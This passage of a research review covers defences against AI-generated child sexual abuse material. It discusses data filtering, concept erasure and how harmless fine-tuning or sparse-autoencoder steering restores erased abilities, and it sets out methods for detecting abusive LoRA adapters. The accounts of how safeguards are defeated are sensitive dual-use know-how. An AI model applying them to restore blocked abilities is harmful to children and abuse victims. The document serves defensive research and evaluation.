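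Kale and colleagues tested how the number of images missed by filtering affects a model's ability to combine two concepts. They trained small models on 4,000 photographs of people with a given hair colour and no glasses, plus a varying number of photographs of people with glasses and a different hair colour. They then measured how often the models drew the missing combination. For blond people in glasses, the rate was about 0.1% with 750 glasses pictures and 1.5% with 1,000. The extra 250 pictures cut Q from about 3,000 attempts to about 200.

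Such a threshold would be encouraging for developers if a filter could get below it. But Kale and colleagues also steered the model towards black hair with glasses, and the combination appeared about 9% of the time with only 64 glasses pictures and 27% with 250. Steering comes closer to measuring what a model can do for someone who is trying to get a particular image. A developer who measured only what the model tends to do by default could easily conclude that a partial clean-up had worked.

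### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues trained pairs of generators from scratch on two public collections. CC3M has 2.3 million varied pictures with tidy captions, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million pictures that contain faces, with much noisier captions. In each pair, one model learned from the whole collection and the other from a filtered version. The researchers estimate that the filter left at least 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. The models in each pair were otherwise trained the same way, so differences between them should come from the filter.

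The researchers generated 2,400 images and recruited 1,135 people online to rate them. At least three people rated each image, saying how confident they were that it showed a child wearing glasses and how old the person looked. A rating of at least "slightly confident" counted as a success.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts needed (Q at 95%), filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| The same, with a more effective way of choosing prompts | 9 | 7 |
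| Prompts needed after fine-tuning the filtered model | One more than without filtering | Same as without filtering |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| The same, with a more effective way of choosing prompts | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Average apparent age after fine-tuning the filtered model | 11.3 | 9.9 |

For users who only typed prompts, the filter removed more than two thirds of the successes, but they still needed only a dozen prompts. A Q of 12 means that between 22% and 24% of prompts succeeded. Koltermann reports that filtering added up to about ten attempts, so the unfiltered model required about two, which implies a success rate of at least 78%.

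After the researchers adjusted for differences in style and picture quality, the children in the filtered models' images also looked six and a half to eight years older. Filtering mostly left the models able to draw teenagers. This could matter to offenders who look for images of younger children, and some US states impose heavier penalties for such images. But filtering doesn't settle the legal problem, because a sexual image of a 15-year-old is also CSAM.

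The age shift also makes the success rate harder to interpret. Raters have to guess whether someone who looks about 17 is a child, and some of the successes were probably borderline. Creţu and colleagues counted a success even when a rater was only slightly confident, so a user with stricter requirements would need more attempts than the table suggests.

### Fine-tuning, even after perfect filtering

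The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, which removed nearly all of the protection. The number of prompts needed fell back to the unfiltered level on LAION-Face and to one above it on CC3M. Raters were still a little less confident than with the unfiltered models, and the children still looked about three years older. The fine-tuning pictures didn't have to show children wearing glasses, because the models had already learned about glasses from adults.

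The filter did not seem to affect personalisation. The researchers adapted both kinds of model to three child actors who had become famous after the training data was collected, and found no significant difference in how often the images showed a child in glasses or resembled the right child. Only five people, all from the team, rated these images, because the researchers thought it unethical to send strangers pictures of identifiable children without consent. A test that small can miss a modest effect, but on CC3M even the largest reduction within the 95% margin of error would be about a third of the filter's effect on users who only typed prompts.

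All of these models had seen some children during training, so a defender of filtering could blame the detector for missing them. To find out what a perfect filter would do, Creţu and colleagues tested an existing generator on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the generator was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the generator on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name might have helped the generator because it contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, so they repeated the experiment with the name's letters scrambled. With more extensive fine-tuning, the result was 85 out of 100.

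Adding the character may have been easy because it is a cartoon and the generator's training data already included many cats and cartoons. Children may be similarly easy to add to a generator trained without them, because its training data would still include adults, whose faces and bodies are much closer to a child's than most subjects are. The experiment therefore makes it very doubtful that better detection alone could protect an open-weight model.

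The Sprigatito test is more hopeful for hosted models, since prompting alone failed completely. Creţu and colleagues also describe an earlier project whose developers removed all people from the training data and then couldn't prompt the model to draw anyone. Removing a subject thoroughly enough seems to stop ordinary prompts from producing it, but current detectors can't identify children well enough to do this across billions of images.

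### What else disappears with the children

The filter removed 27.2% of the pictures in CC3M, although only about 7% showed children. Roughly three of every four pictures it discarded had no child in them. A detector set to miss very few children will also flag many other pictures, so the developer loses usable training data.

Correctly removing pictures of children also has side effects, because those pictures contain other things. On LAION-Face, raters' confidence that a picture generated from the word "playground" showed one fell by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, probably because LAION-Face contains only pictures with faces, and most of the faces in playgrounds belong to children. The drop was too small to be significant on CC3M, which has many pictures without people.

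Filtering also changed how the models depicted mothers. Koltermann reports that the unfiltered models often showed them with babies. In the filtered models' pictures, the babies disappeared, as intended, but the women also looked older, by 12.5 years on CC3M and 8.8 years on LAION-Face after the researchers adjusted for style and quality. On LAION-Face, pictures of women and mothers were more likely to look like paintings or other artwork than like photographs.

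Creţu and colleagues also tried filters with fewer false positives. On LAION-Face, this corrected the age of the mothers and the style of the women in generated images. On CC3M, it made playgrounds harder to generate and mothers more likely to look like artwork, problems the stricter filter hadn't caused to a significant degree. A standard score of overall image quality changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, so a developer who relied on it would probably have missed most of these changes.

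These drawbacks affect lawful users, but they aren't a decisive argument against filtering. Many people would accept odd pictures of playgrounds in exchange for a strong defence against CSAM, but such flaws are harder to justify if an offender can get around the defence with ten more prompts.

### How far the conclusion holds

The models in the study were small and used a design from 2022. The researchers expect newer designs to respond similarly, since filtering changes the data and not the architecture, but they didn't test any. They also expect filtering to be less effective with larger training sets, because more children would slip through and the models would be better at combining what they had learned. The fall in Q from 12 on CC3M to 9 on LAION-Face is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because the LAION-Face filter also caught a smaller share of children (87.3%, compared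 with 93.9%) and the collection contains only pictures with faces.

The filtered models also had a source of information about children besides the pictures the filter missed. The researchers trained only the denoising network from scratch and reused a text encoder trained on unfiltered data, which already represents the word "child" in relation to other words. This could make the filter look worse than one applied to every part of a model, though it is standard industry practice. The Sprigatito test avoids the problem because the character was new to every part of the generator.

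Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, but a hosted provider would normally combine it with other safeguards. The formula for Q suggests that the combination could be much more effective than the filter alone. Suppose 80% of prompts succeed without the filter and 20% with it. The filter alone then raises Q from 2 to 14. If the provider also has an output check that lets through one prohibited image in a hundred, the success rates fall to 0.8% and 0.2%, and the same filter raises Q from 373 to 1,497. The extra 1,124 attempts give the provider many more chances to notice the account.

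This calculation assumes that the check is equally good at recognising images from both models, which may not be true. The children in the filtered models' images looked about 15, and a classifier is more likely to mistake a 15-year-old than a seven-year-old for an adult. Users can also spread their attempts over several accounts, as Creţu and colleagues point out. Still, "limited protection" describes the filter on its own and is not an estimate of what filtering adds to a well-monitored service.

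For open-weight models, "no protection" is a fair description of what a determined user faces. Not every user is determined, however, and some will give up if a model doesn't do what they want immediately. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, make this case using three generations of one family of open-weight image generators. The developer trained the first on data that included adult content, filtered that content out for the second, and apparently let it back in for the third. On a large site for sharing adapted models, they counted the versions that users had tagged as sexual:

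| Generation | Adapted versions tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other versions |
|---|---|---|
| First, with adult content | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Second, filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| Third, apparently unfiltered | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 greatly exaggerates the effect of the filter. The ratios imply about 76,000 other versions of the first generation and only 930 of the second, so people also lost interest in the second generation for harmless purposes. Some said this was because it couldn't produce sexual content, but others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. The ratio is a better guide, and it fell by more than half. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may also have contributed. Their figures cover sexual content of all kinds, most of which may be lawful, and a different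 filter from the one Creţu's team tested. The figures still suggest that many people won't restore a missing ability themselves if another model already has it.

That last condition limits the benefit, since users who abandon a filtered model can download an unfiltered one. Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards in new models can still reduce harm even though older, less restricted models remain available. This argument is strongest when the new model is much better than anything already released, because a user who goes back to an old model then gets poorer results.

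### A different result for language models

Filtering has done much better against fine-tuning in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times as many as models with earlier defences added after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

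One reason for the difference may be the data an attacker has to supply. O'Brien and colleagues think good fine-tuning data could be the main obstacle, and they note that a research set of fairly harmless biology documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to make. Ordinary pictures of children, by contrast, are easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works best against precise knowledge found in a few documents. Knowledge of what a child looks like is much less precise, and a generator that can draw adults already has most of it.

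Their filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained the relevant text. An uploaded photograph might similarly supply an image editor with the child that its training data lacked. Creţu and colleagues tested generation only from text, so their results don't measure this. But most of NCMEC's 2025 reports of people using AI to make CSAM involved altering existing abuse files, which a filter on training data may do little to prevent.

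O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a second defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of the unwanted subject. The combination resisted attacks that defeated filtering alone, including those that put the missing information in the prompt. It still failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Outsiders can rarely tell how well a commercial developer has filtered its data. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular families of open-weight video generators and found that only two of the developers reported filtering out sexual content. One had published a single sentence about it, and the other mentioned it in reply to an email. The first developer's model was among the most heavily used for sexual videos. None of the ten developers reported testing whether fine-tuning could restore a model's ability to generate sexual content.

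## Erased concepts that return after fine-tuning

The filtered generators in Creţu's experiments regained nearly all their ability to draw children once the researchers trained them on pictures of children. Concept erasure can fail even when the fine-tuning images don't show the erased concept. Since 2024, several groups have erased nudity from a generator, fine-tuned it on cartoon monsters or photographs of a dog, and found that it produced nudity more often again. A filtered model has learned little about the missing subject, whereas an erased model learned it in full before the developer changed how it responds to requests for it.

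### What erasure changes

Most erasure methods train the finished model to make a different noise prediction when the prompt names the unwanted subject. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, give a common form of the new target:

ε̂_target = ε̂_orig(z_t, ∅) − λ [ε̂_orig(z_t, c) − ε̂_orig(z_t, ∅)]

Here c is a prompt for the unwanted subject, ∅ is a blank prompt, and ε̂_orig is the original model's prediction. The term in brackets is how far the subject's name shifts the prediction, and the formula reverses that shift, scaled by λ. If one number in the prediction is 5 for a blank prompt and 7 for the subject, then λ = 1 gives a target of 3. With λ = 0, the model would treat the request as a blank prompt. Other methods calculate new cross-attention weights directly, without training.

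The target covers only requests for c. It doesn't require the model to lose whatever it uses to draw the subject, and most of the weights stay close to their old values. So when a developer tries a list of prompts and sees no nudity, the test shows only that the model suppresses nudity for those prompts. Removal would mean that the model had to learn the subject again. Even before any fine-tuning, a model can still produce a subject that was supposedly erased. After Li, Xiong and colleagues erased nudity with ESD, an early and much-studied method, 44% of ordinary test prompts still produced an image that their detector counted as a failure. With adversarial prompts, the figure was 76%.

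### Nudity after training on cartoons

In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a user customises an erased model with no wish to defeat the safeguard. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight generator from 2022, and erased nudity from it with ESD and with a more aggressive method called SDD. They then fine-tuned the erased models on three sets of cartoon pictures. Two of the sets, of Pokémon and Naruto characters, are common in tutorials. They chose the third, from the anime site Danbooru, because its pictures are near the boundary between safe and unsafe. They checked by hand that no picture showed overt nudity, and generated the captions automatically to keep harmful words out.

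The table gives the share of images with exposed body parts when the researchers prompted each model for nudity, explicitly or by suggestion. "Modular" is their proposed defence.

| Erasure method and type of fine-tuning | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, whole model | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
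| ESD, LoRA adapter | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| ESD, modular | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| SDD, whole model | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
| SDD, LoRA adapter | 3.7% | 21.3% | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| SDD, modular | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

Without the modular defence, every erased model became less safe after fine-tuning on each set of images, though none became as unsafe as the original model. The Pokémon results are the clearest evidence, because few of those pictures resemble a human body. The more closely the pictures resembled the erased subject, the greater the damage. In a separate comparison, however, a model erased across all its weights produced about as many unsafe images after receiving a Pokémon adapter (8.9%) as before (9.2%).

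Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1, a newer open-weight model, on Pokémon pictures. They saw more undressed figures afterwards, but give only examples, not a rate. They did measure how often FLUX.1 drew artists' signatures when prompted for them. The rate rose from 3% of images before fine-tuning to 25% after, although the Pokémon pictures contained no signatures. These results show that a hidden ability can return, but we can't tell which safeguard failed because the developer hasn't published how it suppressed either subject.

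Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) had reported the same effect two months earlier in *Unstable Unlearning*. They tried seven erasure methods on celebrities, a fictional character, everyday objects and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. After they used ESD to erase 100 celebrities, a face classifier recognised the right person in 14% of images. Fine-tuning on other celebrities raised this to 95%. Pictures of other celebrities are harmless but related to what was erased, which may explain why the erased concepts returned so much more completely than with the cartoons.

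The results for one method, UCE, changed little in their tests. The rate for erased celebrities was below 1% before and after fine-tuning. The rate for unsafe content rose only from 65% to 67%, but only because UCE had suppressed so little of it to begin with. Li, Xiong and colleagues later found that UCE's failure rate on nudity rose from 28% to 54% after fine-tuning on pictures of a dog. A method that keeps one concept erased after fine-tuning may therefore fail to do so for another.

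Some erased concepts also returned in response to prompts that didn't mention them. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased objects including cars from a model, but after fine-tuning, it generated a car when prompted for an aeroplane. If the same thing happened with nudity, users would see it without having requested it or trained the model to produce it.

### Why unrelated pictures undo the erasure

Kim and colleagues found that unsafe images increased quickly at the start of fine-tuning, before the pictures took on the cartoon style. The models seemed to move back towards their original weights before learning the new subject.

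Adapters let the researchers check this, because each adapter is a separate set of weight changes. With W₀ for the original weights, the finished model is

W′ = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

where ΔW_safe is the erasure and ΔW_ft is what the model learned from the new pictures. If ΔW_ft contained only a new subject, it should have no particular effect on nudity. The researchers trained one such adapter on photographs of sneakers with the erasure in place, then attached it to the original model without the erasure. Of the resulting images, 62% were harmful. An adapter that had learned the same sneakers without the erasure in place gave 32%. The first adapter had evidently learned something besides sneakers, and the likeliest candidate is a partial reversal of ΔW_safe.

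Fine-tuning on sneakers can bring back an erased subject probably because erasure makes the model slightly worse at predicting noise in general, so undoing some of it quickly reduces the training error on almost any picture. Suriyakumar and colleagues reach a compatible result by analysing a simplified, linear diffusion model. In that model, some of the erased subject must return if fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that overlap at all with those in which erasure moved them. Even a small overlap can have a large effect, because the weights can drift a long way in directions that hardly affect the training error. The proof covers only the simplified model, but it fits the pattern in the table, where fine-tuning on the pictures closest to the erased subject undid the most erasure.

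### Taking the safeguard off during training

The defence that Kim and colleagues propose, Modular LoRA, follows directly from this diagnosis. The user detaches the erasure adapter, trains the new adapter on the original model, and attaches both for use:

W* = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW*_ft

Since ΔW_safe is absent during training, the new adapter has nothing to reverse. On average across the three cartoon sets, the modular version of SDD produced exposed body parts in 1.8% of images, compared with 29.1% after ordinary adapter training. For ESD, the figures were 6.1% and 17.1%. The models learned new subjects about as well as before. Results were weaker for violent and other harmful content, where the modular version of ESD still produced inappropriate images 48.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% after ordinary adapter training.

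The method works only if whoever trains the model has the original version, without the erasure, and adds the erasure back afterward. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can do both. But a developer who releases the weights in this form gives everyone an unguarded model and a removable safeguard, so for open weights the method helps only users who want to keep the protection. The researchers call it an intermediate solution.

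### What remains inside an erased model

If fine-tuning on images of sneakers can bring nudity back, the model must still contain something after erasure that the training could reuse. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for it without fine-tuning the model. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. The activity consists of thousands of numbers that mean little individually, but a single feature often responds to something a person can recognise.

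The researchers ran the original and the erased model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the subject, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog. They kept the cases in which the original drew the cat and the erased model didn't. They trained the autoencoder only on the original model's activity, then used it to read both models so they could compare them feature by feature. They picked a few dozen features that responded strongly to the subject in the original model but only weakly in the erased one. They built one fixed signal from the original's responses and added it to the erased model's activity while it generated pictures of new scenes, leaving the weights and prompts unchanged. As a control, they added the same values to randomly chosen features.

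The experiment covered 13 subjects and six erasure methods. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable cases, and in 40 of those the erased subject returned at a rate at least 20 percentage points above the control.

| Subjects | Combinations tested | Subject recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles, characters and logos | 39 | 14 |

Nudity returned under all five methods that the researchers could test, in 48% to 77% of images, while the random signal never exceeded 6%.

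The total of 40 is probably too high, because the researchers had two rules for deciding where in the model to add the signal and counted a combination if either rule worked on the same test scenes. One rule alone gave 37 and the other 22. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new images for one combination, cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with none for the control and 76% in the original test. Detectors can also respond to fragments, and some images showed cat fur without a cat. Human judges found a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 sampled images, against 1 of 20 for the control.

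A more basic difficulty is that the added signal comes from the original model, so it carries information about the subject that erasure may have destroyed. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the erased model retains. Still, the signal is the same at every position in the picture, so it can't contain the shape of a cat. The erased model seems to supply the shape itself, which suggests that much of its ability to draw a cat survives and that erasure mainly stops prompts from triggering it. An erasure method can withstand fine-tuning without removing the ability. In the 2024 tests, UCE kept erased objects from returning after fine-tuning, yet the audit recovered all four of its objects, or three if cats have to pass the fresh test.

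### Defences built to survive fine-tuning

Newer methods try to prepare the model for later training. ResAlign, which Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, rehearses it. During erasure the software repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy in one of many ways, and measures how much harmful ability returns. It then adjusts the real model to minimise

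L_harm(θ) + αR(θ) + β [L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

The first term is low when the model with weights θ is bad at drawing harmful pictures. The second, R, penalises damage to harmless ones. The bracket, which is new, measures how much harmful ability the fine-tuned copy θ_FT has regained. The numbers α and β set the balance between the terms. According to the researchers' analysis, the bracket steers the model towards a region where small changes to the weights in any direction have little effect on harmful ability. Ordinary erasure may leave the model where even a small change to the weights, from training on any data, has a large effect.

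In tests by ResAlign's developers, the original model produced sexual images for 36% of a set of risky prompts. An earlier erasure method, AdvUnlearn, reduced this to 1.8%, but harmless fine-tuning raised it to 10.4% on one collection of pictures and 29.8% on another. With ResAlign, the rate rose from 0.14% to 1.9% and 6.9% respectively. This is a large improvement over AdvUnlearn, but 6.9% is almost 50 times ResAlign's starting rate. By the difficulty measure in Creţu's security game, a user would need over 2,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success against ResAlign before fine-tuning, and 43 at the 6.9% rate.

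Li, Xiong and colleagues took a different approach with a method called SHACE. They observed that some attention heads, the parallel units that perform cross-attention, hardly change during fine-tuning. SHACE leaves those heads alone and puts the erasure into the others. The researchers compared it with six other methods by fine-tuning each erased model on pictures of a dog. These are the failure rates for nudity after one common form of personalisation:

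| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | After | Adversarial prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

Co-Erasing performed as well as SHACE right after erasure but far worse once a user had fine-tuned the model on images of one dog, so testing only at release isn't enough. SHACE had the lowest failure rates after fine-tuning, but ResAlign's rates rose less. Which method is more persistent therefore depends on whether a developer cares about the final rate or the increase. The rates need careful interpretation because the detector counts bare feet, armpits and bellies as failures, so an image of a clothed person without shoes could count.

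The explanation behind SHACE is also less certain than its results. In a test that erased guns, the failure rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning when no heads were protected. Protecting the most stable heads held it to 6%, but protecting the same number of random heads, or of the least stable ones, held it to 4%. Protecting the most stable heads gave much better results on adversarial prompts, though most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. Limiting where erasure can act clearly helped, but it may not matter very much which heads the method protects.

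Both defences assume that the new pictures are harmless. ResAlign weakened as Li, Gu and colleagues mixed more explicit images into the training data, although it still did better than its rivals. They doubt that perfect resistance is possible, because these models learn new subjects easily and a person can always teach them the erased subject as if it were new. Li, Xiong and colleagues likewise offer no guarantee against deliberate relearning. A related family of defences, called immunisation, aims to stop deliberate retraining. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with artists' styles in which the protection weakened greatly, and sometimes disappeared, when the later training differed from what the defender had anticipated.

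For open-weight models, the newer methods help prevent fine-tuning from restoring erased concepts by accident, and they somewhat delay people who try to restore them deliberately. Preventing accidents matters because many people customise generators for ordinary reasons. A model that stays safe after fine-tuning exposes fewer of them, and fewer of the people they share it with, to unwanted images.

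### Fine-tuning as a service

A company that sells fine-tuning on its own computers keeps the resulting model and can screen customers' pictures for explicit images and known CSAM. But Kim and colleagues point out that these filters don't stop erased concepts from returning, because the pictures that bring them back are harmless. Their experiment used pictures of Pokémon, which a human reviewer would have had no reason to reject.

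In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) call a provider an "unintentional attacker" when it fine-tunes a model on a customer's harmless pictures and weakens the safeguard without anyone noticing, while the results still look good. Their benchmark scores erased models on how well they stay safe after harmless fine-tuning, as well as on image quality and how closely the pictures follow the prompt. They found that safety often broke down, both in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and in newer models. For the stronger erasure methods, training an adapter usually did less damage than retraining the whole model.

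The provider's advantage is that it can test the model after training, but automatic detectors make mistakes. When Alam and colleagues compared their detector with human judgments on a small sample, it missed 10% of the images that people labelled as unsafe for nudity and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe ones. If fine-tuning tripled a model's true rate of unsafe images from 2% to 6%, a detector with those error rates would flag 13.6% of images before and 16.7% after. A provider would learn little from the second figure alone. It needs to run the same prompts before and after training, generate enough images to detect a three-point difference, and have people check some of the flagged images. This can show whether nudity has returned, but the provider can't legally run the test for CSAM, so it has to infer whether the model can generate that too.

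A hosted service can also tolerate weaker erasure, because fine-tuning leaves its prompt checks and output classifiers intact. The provider can use the modular method too, since customers never handle the separate parts. These advantages end if the provider lets customers download the finished model. It is then in the same position as the developer of an open-weight model, except that it has seen the training images and had a chance to test the result before releasing it.

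## Detecting what a private fine-tune was trained on

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can look at their training images, but a site that hosts finished adapters usually can't. The site receives a LoRA adapter, the uploader's description, and perhaps a few sample pictures the uploader chose. From these it has to decide whether to publish an adapter made from a private image database.

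Some of these databases contain images of real abuse. In a case study for Partnership on AI, Thorn reports that offenders fine-tune open-weight models on existing abuse images to make new explicit images of the same children, sometimes using LoRA adapters. Kale and colleagues add that the new images can show a victim in violent acts that aren't in the originals. It isn't clear how common such adapters are. Thorn found that photorealistic AI-generated images made up about 1% of the CSAM files it sampled in communities dedicated to abuse, but the number of adapters can't be inferred from this figure because one adapter can produce any number of images.

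### What the uploader's description leaves out

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform. Of these files, 21% came with a detailed record of how the uploader had trained them, including information about the images and captions. Another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the amount of training and one keyword. The level of detail depended largely on the training software, so a sparse record isn't suspicious in itself. Because the uploader controls what the record contains, even a detailed one isn't good evidence that an adapter is harmless.

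Platforms still rely heavily on this information. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one site on which 33,804 of 221,304 models and adapters, or 15%, were flagged as depicting real people. Such flags work less well when an uploader omits or disguises the subject.

Platforms can also compare uploads with a list of digital fingerprints of known abusive models. Kale and colleagues point out that the usual kind of fingerprint finds only exact copies of a file. It can't identify a new adapter, however closely that adapter resembles one on the list.

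### The legal barrier to testing by generation

A platform can't test an adapted model by prompting it for CSAM, because US law reserves such tests for law enforcement. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) found no US exemption for approved testers. England and Wales have legislated for authorised testing, but the scheme was not yet operating when the paper was written in November 2026.

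In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a wholly synthetic image is protected speech unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. Whether an image is obscene depends partly on community standards and on any serious artistic or scientific value, which software can't determine from the pixels. A tester therefore can't judge whether an image is unlawful until after generating it. If the adapter depicts a known victim, the image would show an identifiable child.

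The law on intimate images of adults is less uniform. England and Wales prohibit creating them without consent, while the US federal Take It Down Act covers distribution but not creation. Some American platforms might therefore be able to test an adapter lawfully, depending on state law. But Mai and colleagues describe a person who suspects that a hosted model was made to produce intimate images of them. If the platform checked the complaint by generating pictures, it would risk creating more of the images the person wants to prevent.

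### How Gaussian probing works

A team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed a test that looks at a model's internal activity instead of its pictures. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, call it Gaussian probing, after the bell-curve distribution of the random noise it uses. It has five steps:

1. Attach the adapter to its base model.
2. Feed in a patch of random noise, with no prompt.
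3. Run a series of denoising steps, and at each one record the activity in chosen layers of the network.
4. Average the recordings over all the steps, then repeat with other patches of noise and average those results too.
5. Give the final list of averages to a classifier, which assigns the adapter to a category.

In symbols, let H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν) be the activity at step t when the model has adapter Δ and starts from noise ν. With T steps and m patches of noise, the adapter's signature is

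Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ)

Suppose one internal unit has values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 over three steps, which average 0.4. If the average for a second patch of noise is 0.6, that unit's entry in the signature is 0.5, the mean of the two. The real signature contains many such entries. For each category, the classifier multiplies the entries by learned numbers and adds the results to get a score, then picks the category with the highest score. It learns those numbers from adapters whose categories are already known.

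Noise is a natural input because every picture begins as noise, and using it means that nobody has to guess which words an offender would type. It also gives a sensible measure of what an adapter changes. For a small adapter, the shift in activity is approximately

H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν) − H⁽ᵗ⁾(0; ν) ≈ Jₜ Δ

where Jₜ measures how sensitive the activity is to each weight. A large change to a weight that hardly affects the computation counts for little, while a small change to an influential weight counts for a lot.

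The researchers decided against searching for inputs that separate the categories better than random noise does, because such inputs might lead the model to generate CSAM, and the search might count as intent to generate it. An earlier method of auditing models without generating images was also unsuitable because it needs sample images of the category being checked.

The test may still raise legal questions even if it never produces a finished picture. Mai and colleagues note that official guidance in both countries treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, and a nearly finished latent might fit that description. Suriyakumar told Zewe that "we never run the model all the way to the end", which reduces the concern, and the averaged signature no longer contains any particular picture. A platform would still want legal advice on the data that exists briefly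 during the test.

### Tests on lawful adapters

Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested the method on adult pornography, which they could lawfully use for training. They made 1,000 adapters from pornographic images and 1,000 from harmless ones such as landscapes, artworks and photographs of people. They varied the training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't use them as clues. They ran the tests on three open-weight base models with 860 million to 12 billion weights.

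Gaussian probing separated the two groups almost perfectly when the classifier had already seen adapters trained on the same image collections. In a harder test, the researchers trained the classifier without any adapters from one harmless and one pornographic collection, then tested it on adapters from those two collections. Gaussian probing still did well, but a simpler method that compresses the raw weights and classifies them directly did better on two of the three base models.

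The researchers argue that the simpler method relied on peculiarities of particular image collections. It could often tell two harmless collections apart, or two pornographic ones. On two base models, Gaussian probing was close to chance at this and was good only at separating pornographic collections from harmless ones. The explanation is incomplete, because a classifier that recognised only particular collections should have failed on collections it had never seen. The raw weights probably also contained useful information about the content.

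A test with adapters from a public sharing site gives a better reason to prefer Gaussian probing. People who make explicit adapters tend to train them somewhat differently from people who make harmless ones, and a classifier can learn to detect those differences instead of the content. Gaussian probing and the raw-weight method at first did equally well on AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen explicit adapter above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). When the researchers removed one of the training differences from the test adapters, the raw-weight method fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while Gaussian probing stayed above 0.92.

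### The test on real CSAM adapters

The team then tested adapters specialised for CSAM. Authorised organisations kept all the illegal material, and the researchers never possessed the adapters or generated anything with them. The researchers withhold details of where the adapters came from. For comparison, they took about 1,000 harmless and 1,000 explicit adult adapters from the public site.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Identified | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
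|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| Middle | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| Largest | 74 | 74 | 4% |

The figures in the last column follow from the small samples. A method that misses 15% of CSAM adapters would still identify 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty, since 0.85¹⁸ is roughly 0.05. This assumes that the adapters are an independent, representative sample. If several came from one source, they could resemble each other, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

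The 100% accuracy reported in Zewe's article for MIT is the method's detection rate for CSAM adapters, which doesn't count false alarms. The classifier wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of harmless adapters as CSAM on the two smaller base models, but 4.2% on the largest. It also labelled roughly 2% to 4% of the explicit adult adapters as CSAM. Some of those may have been trained on CSAM, so the researchers recommend inspecting them further before counting them as mistakes.

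Another weakness of the comparison is that the CSAM adapters came through authorised organisations, while the others came from a public site. Any systematic difference between these sources could have helped the classifier, much as peculiarities of image collections could have helped the raw-weight method. The researchers claim only that the groups are separable under these conditions, not that detection would be near-perfect in use. The result is still the most direct evidence available, because the other methods have no results on real CSAM adapters.

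### Reading the weights directly

Africa and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in July 2026 that never runs the model. It relies on a simple picture of what an adapter does. If an adapter has learned a single subject, the matrix ΔW that it adds to one of the model's weight matrices might look roughly like this:

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

For an input x, the adapter adds γ(aᵀx)w to the network's activations. The vector a determines which inputs the adapter responds to, w is the direction of the change, and γ is its strength. The researchers want to find w, which represents the subject the adapter adds to the picture.

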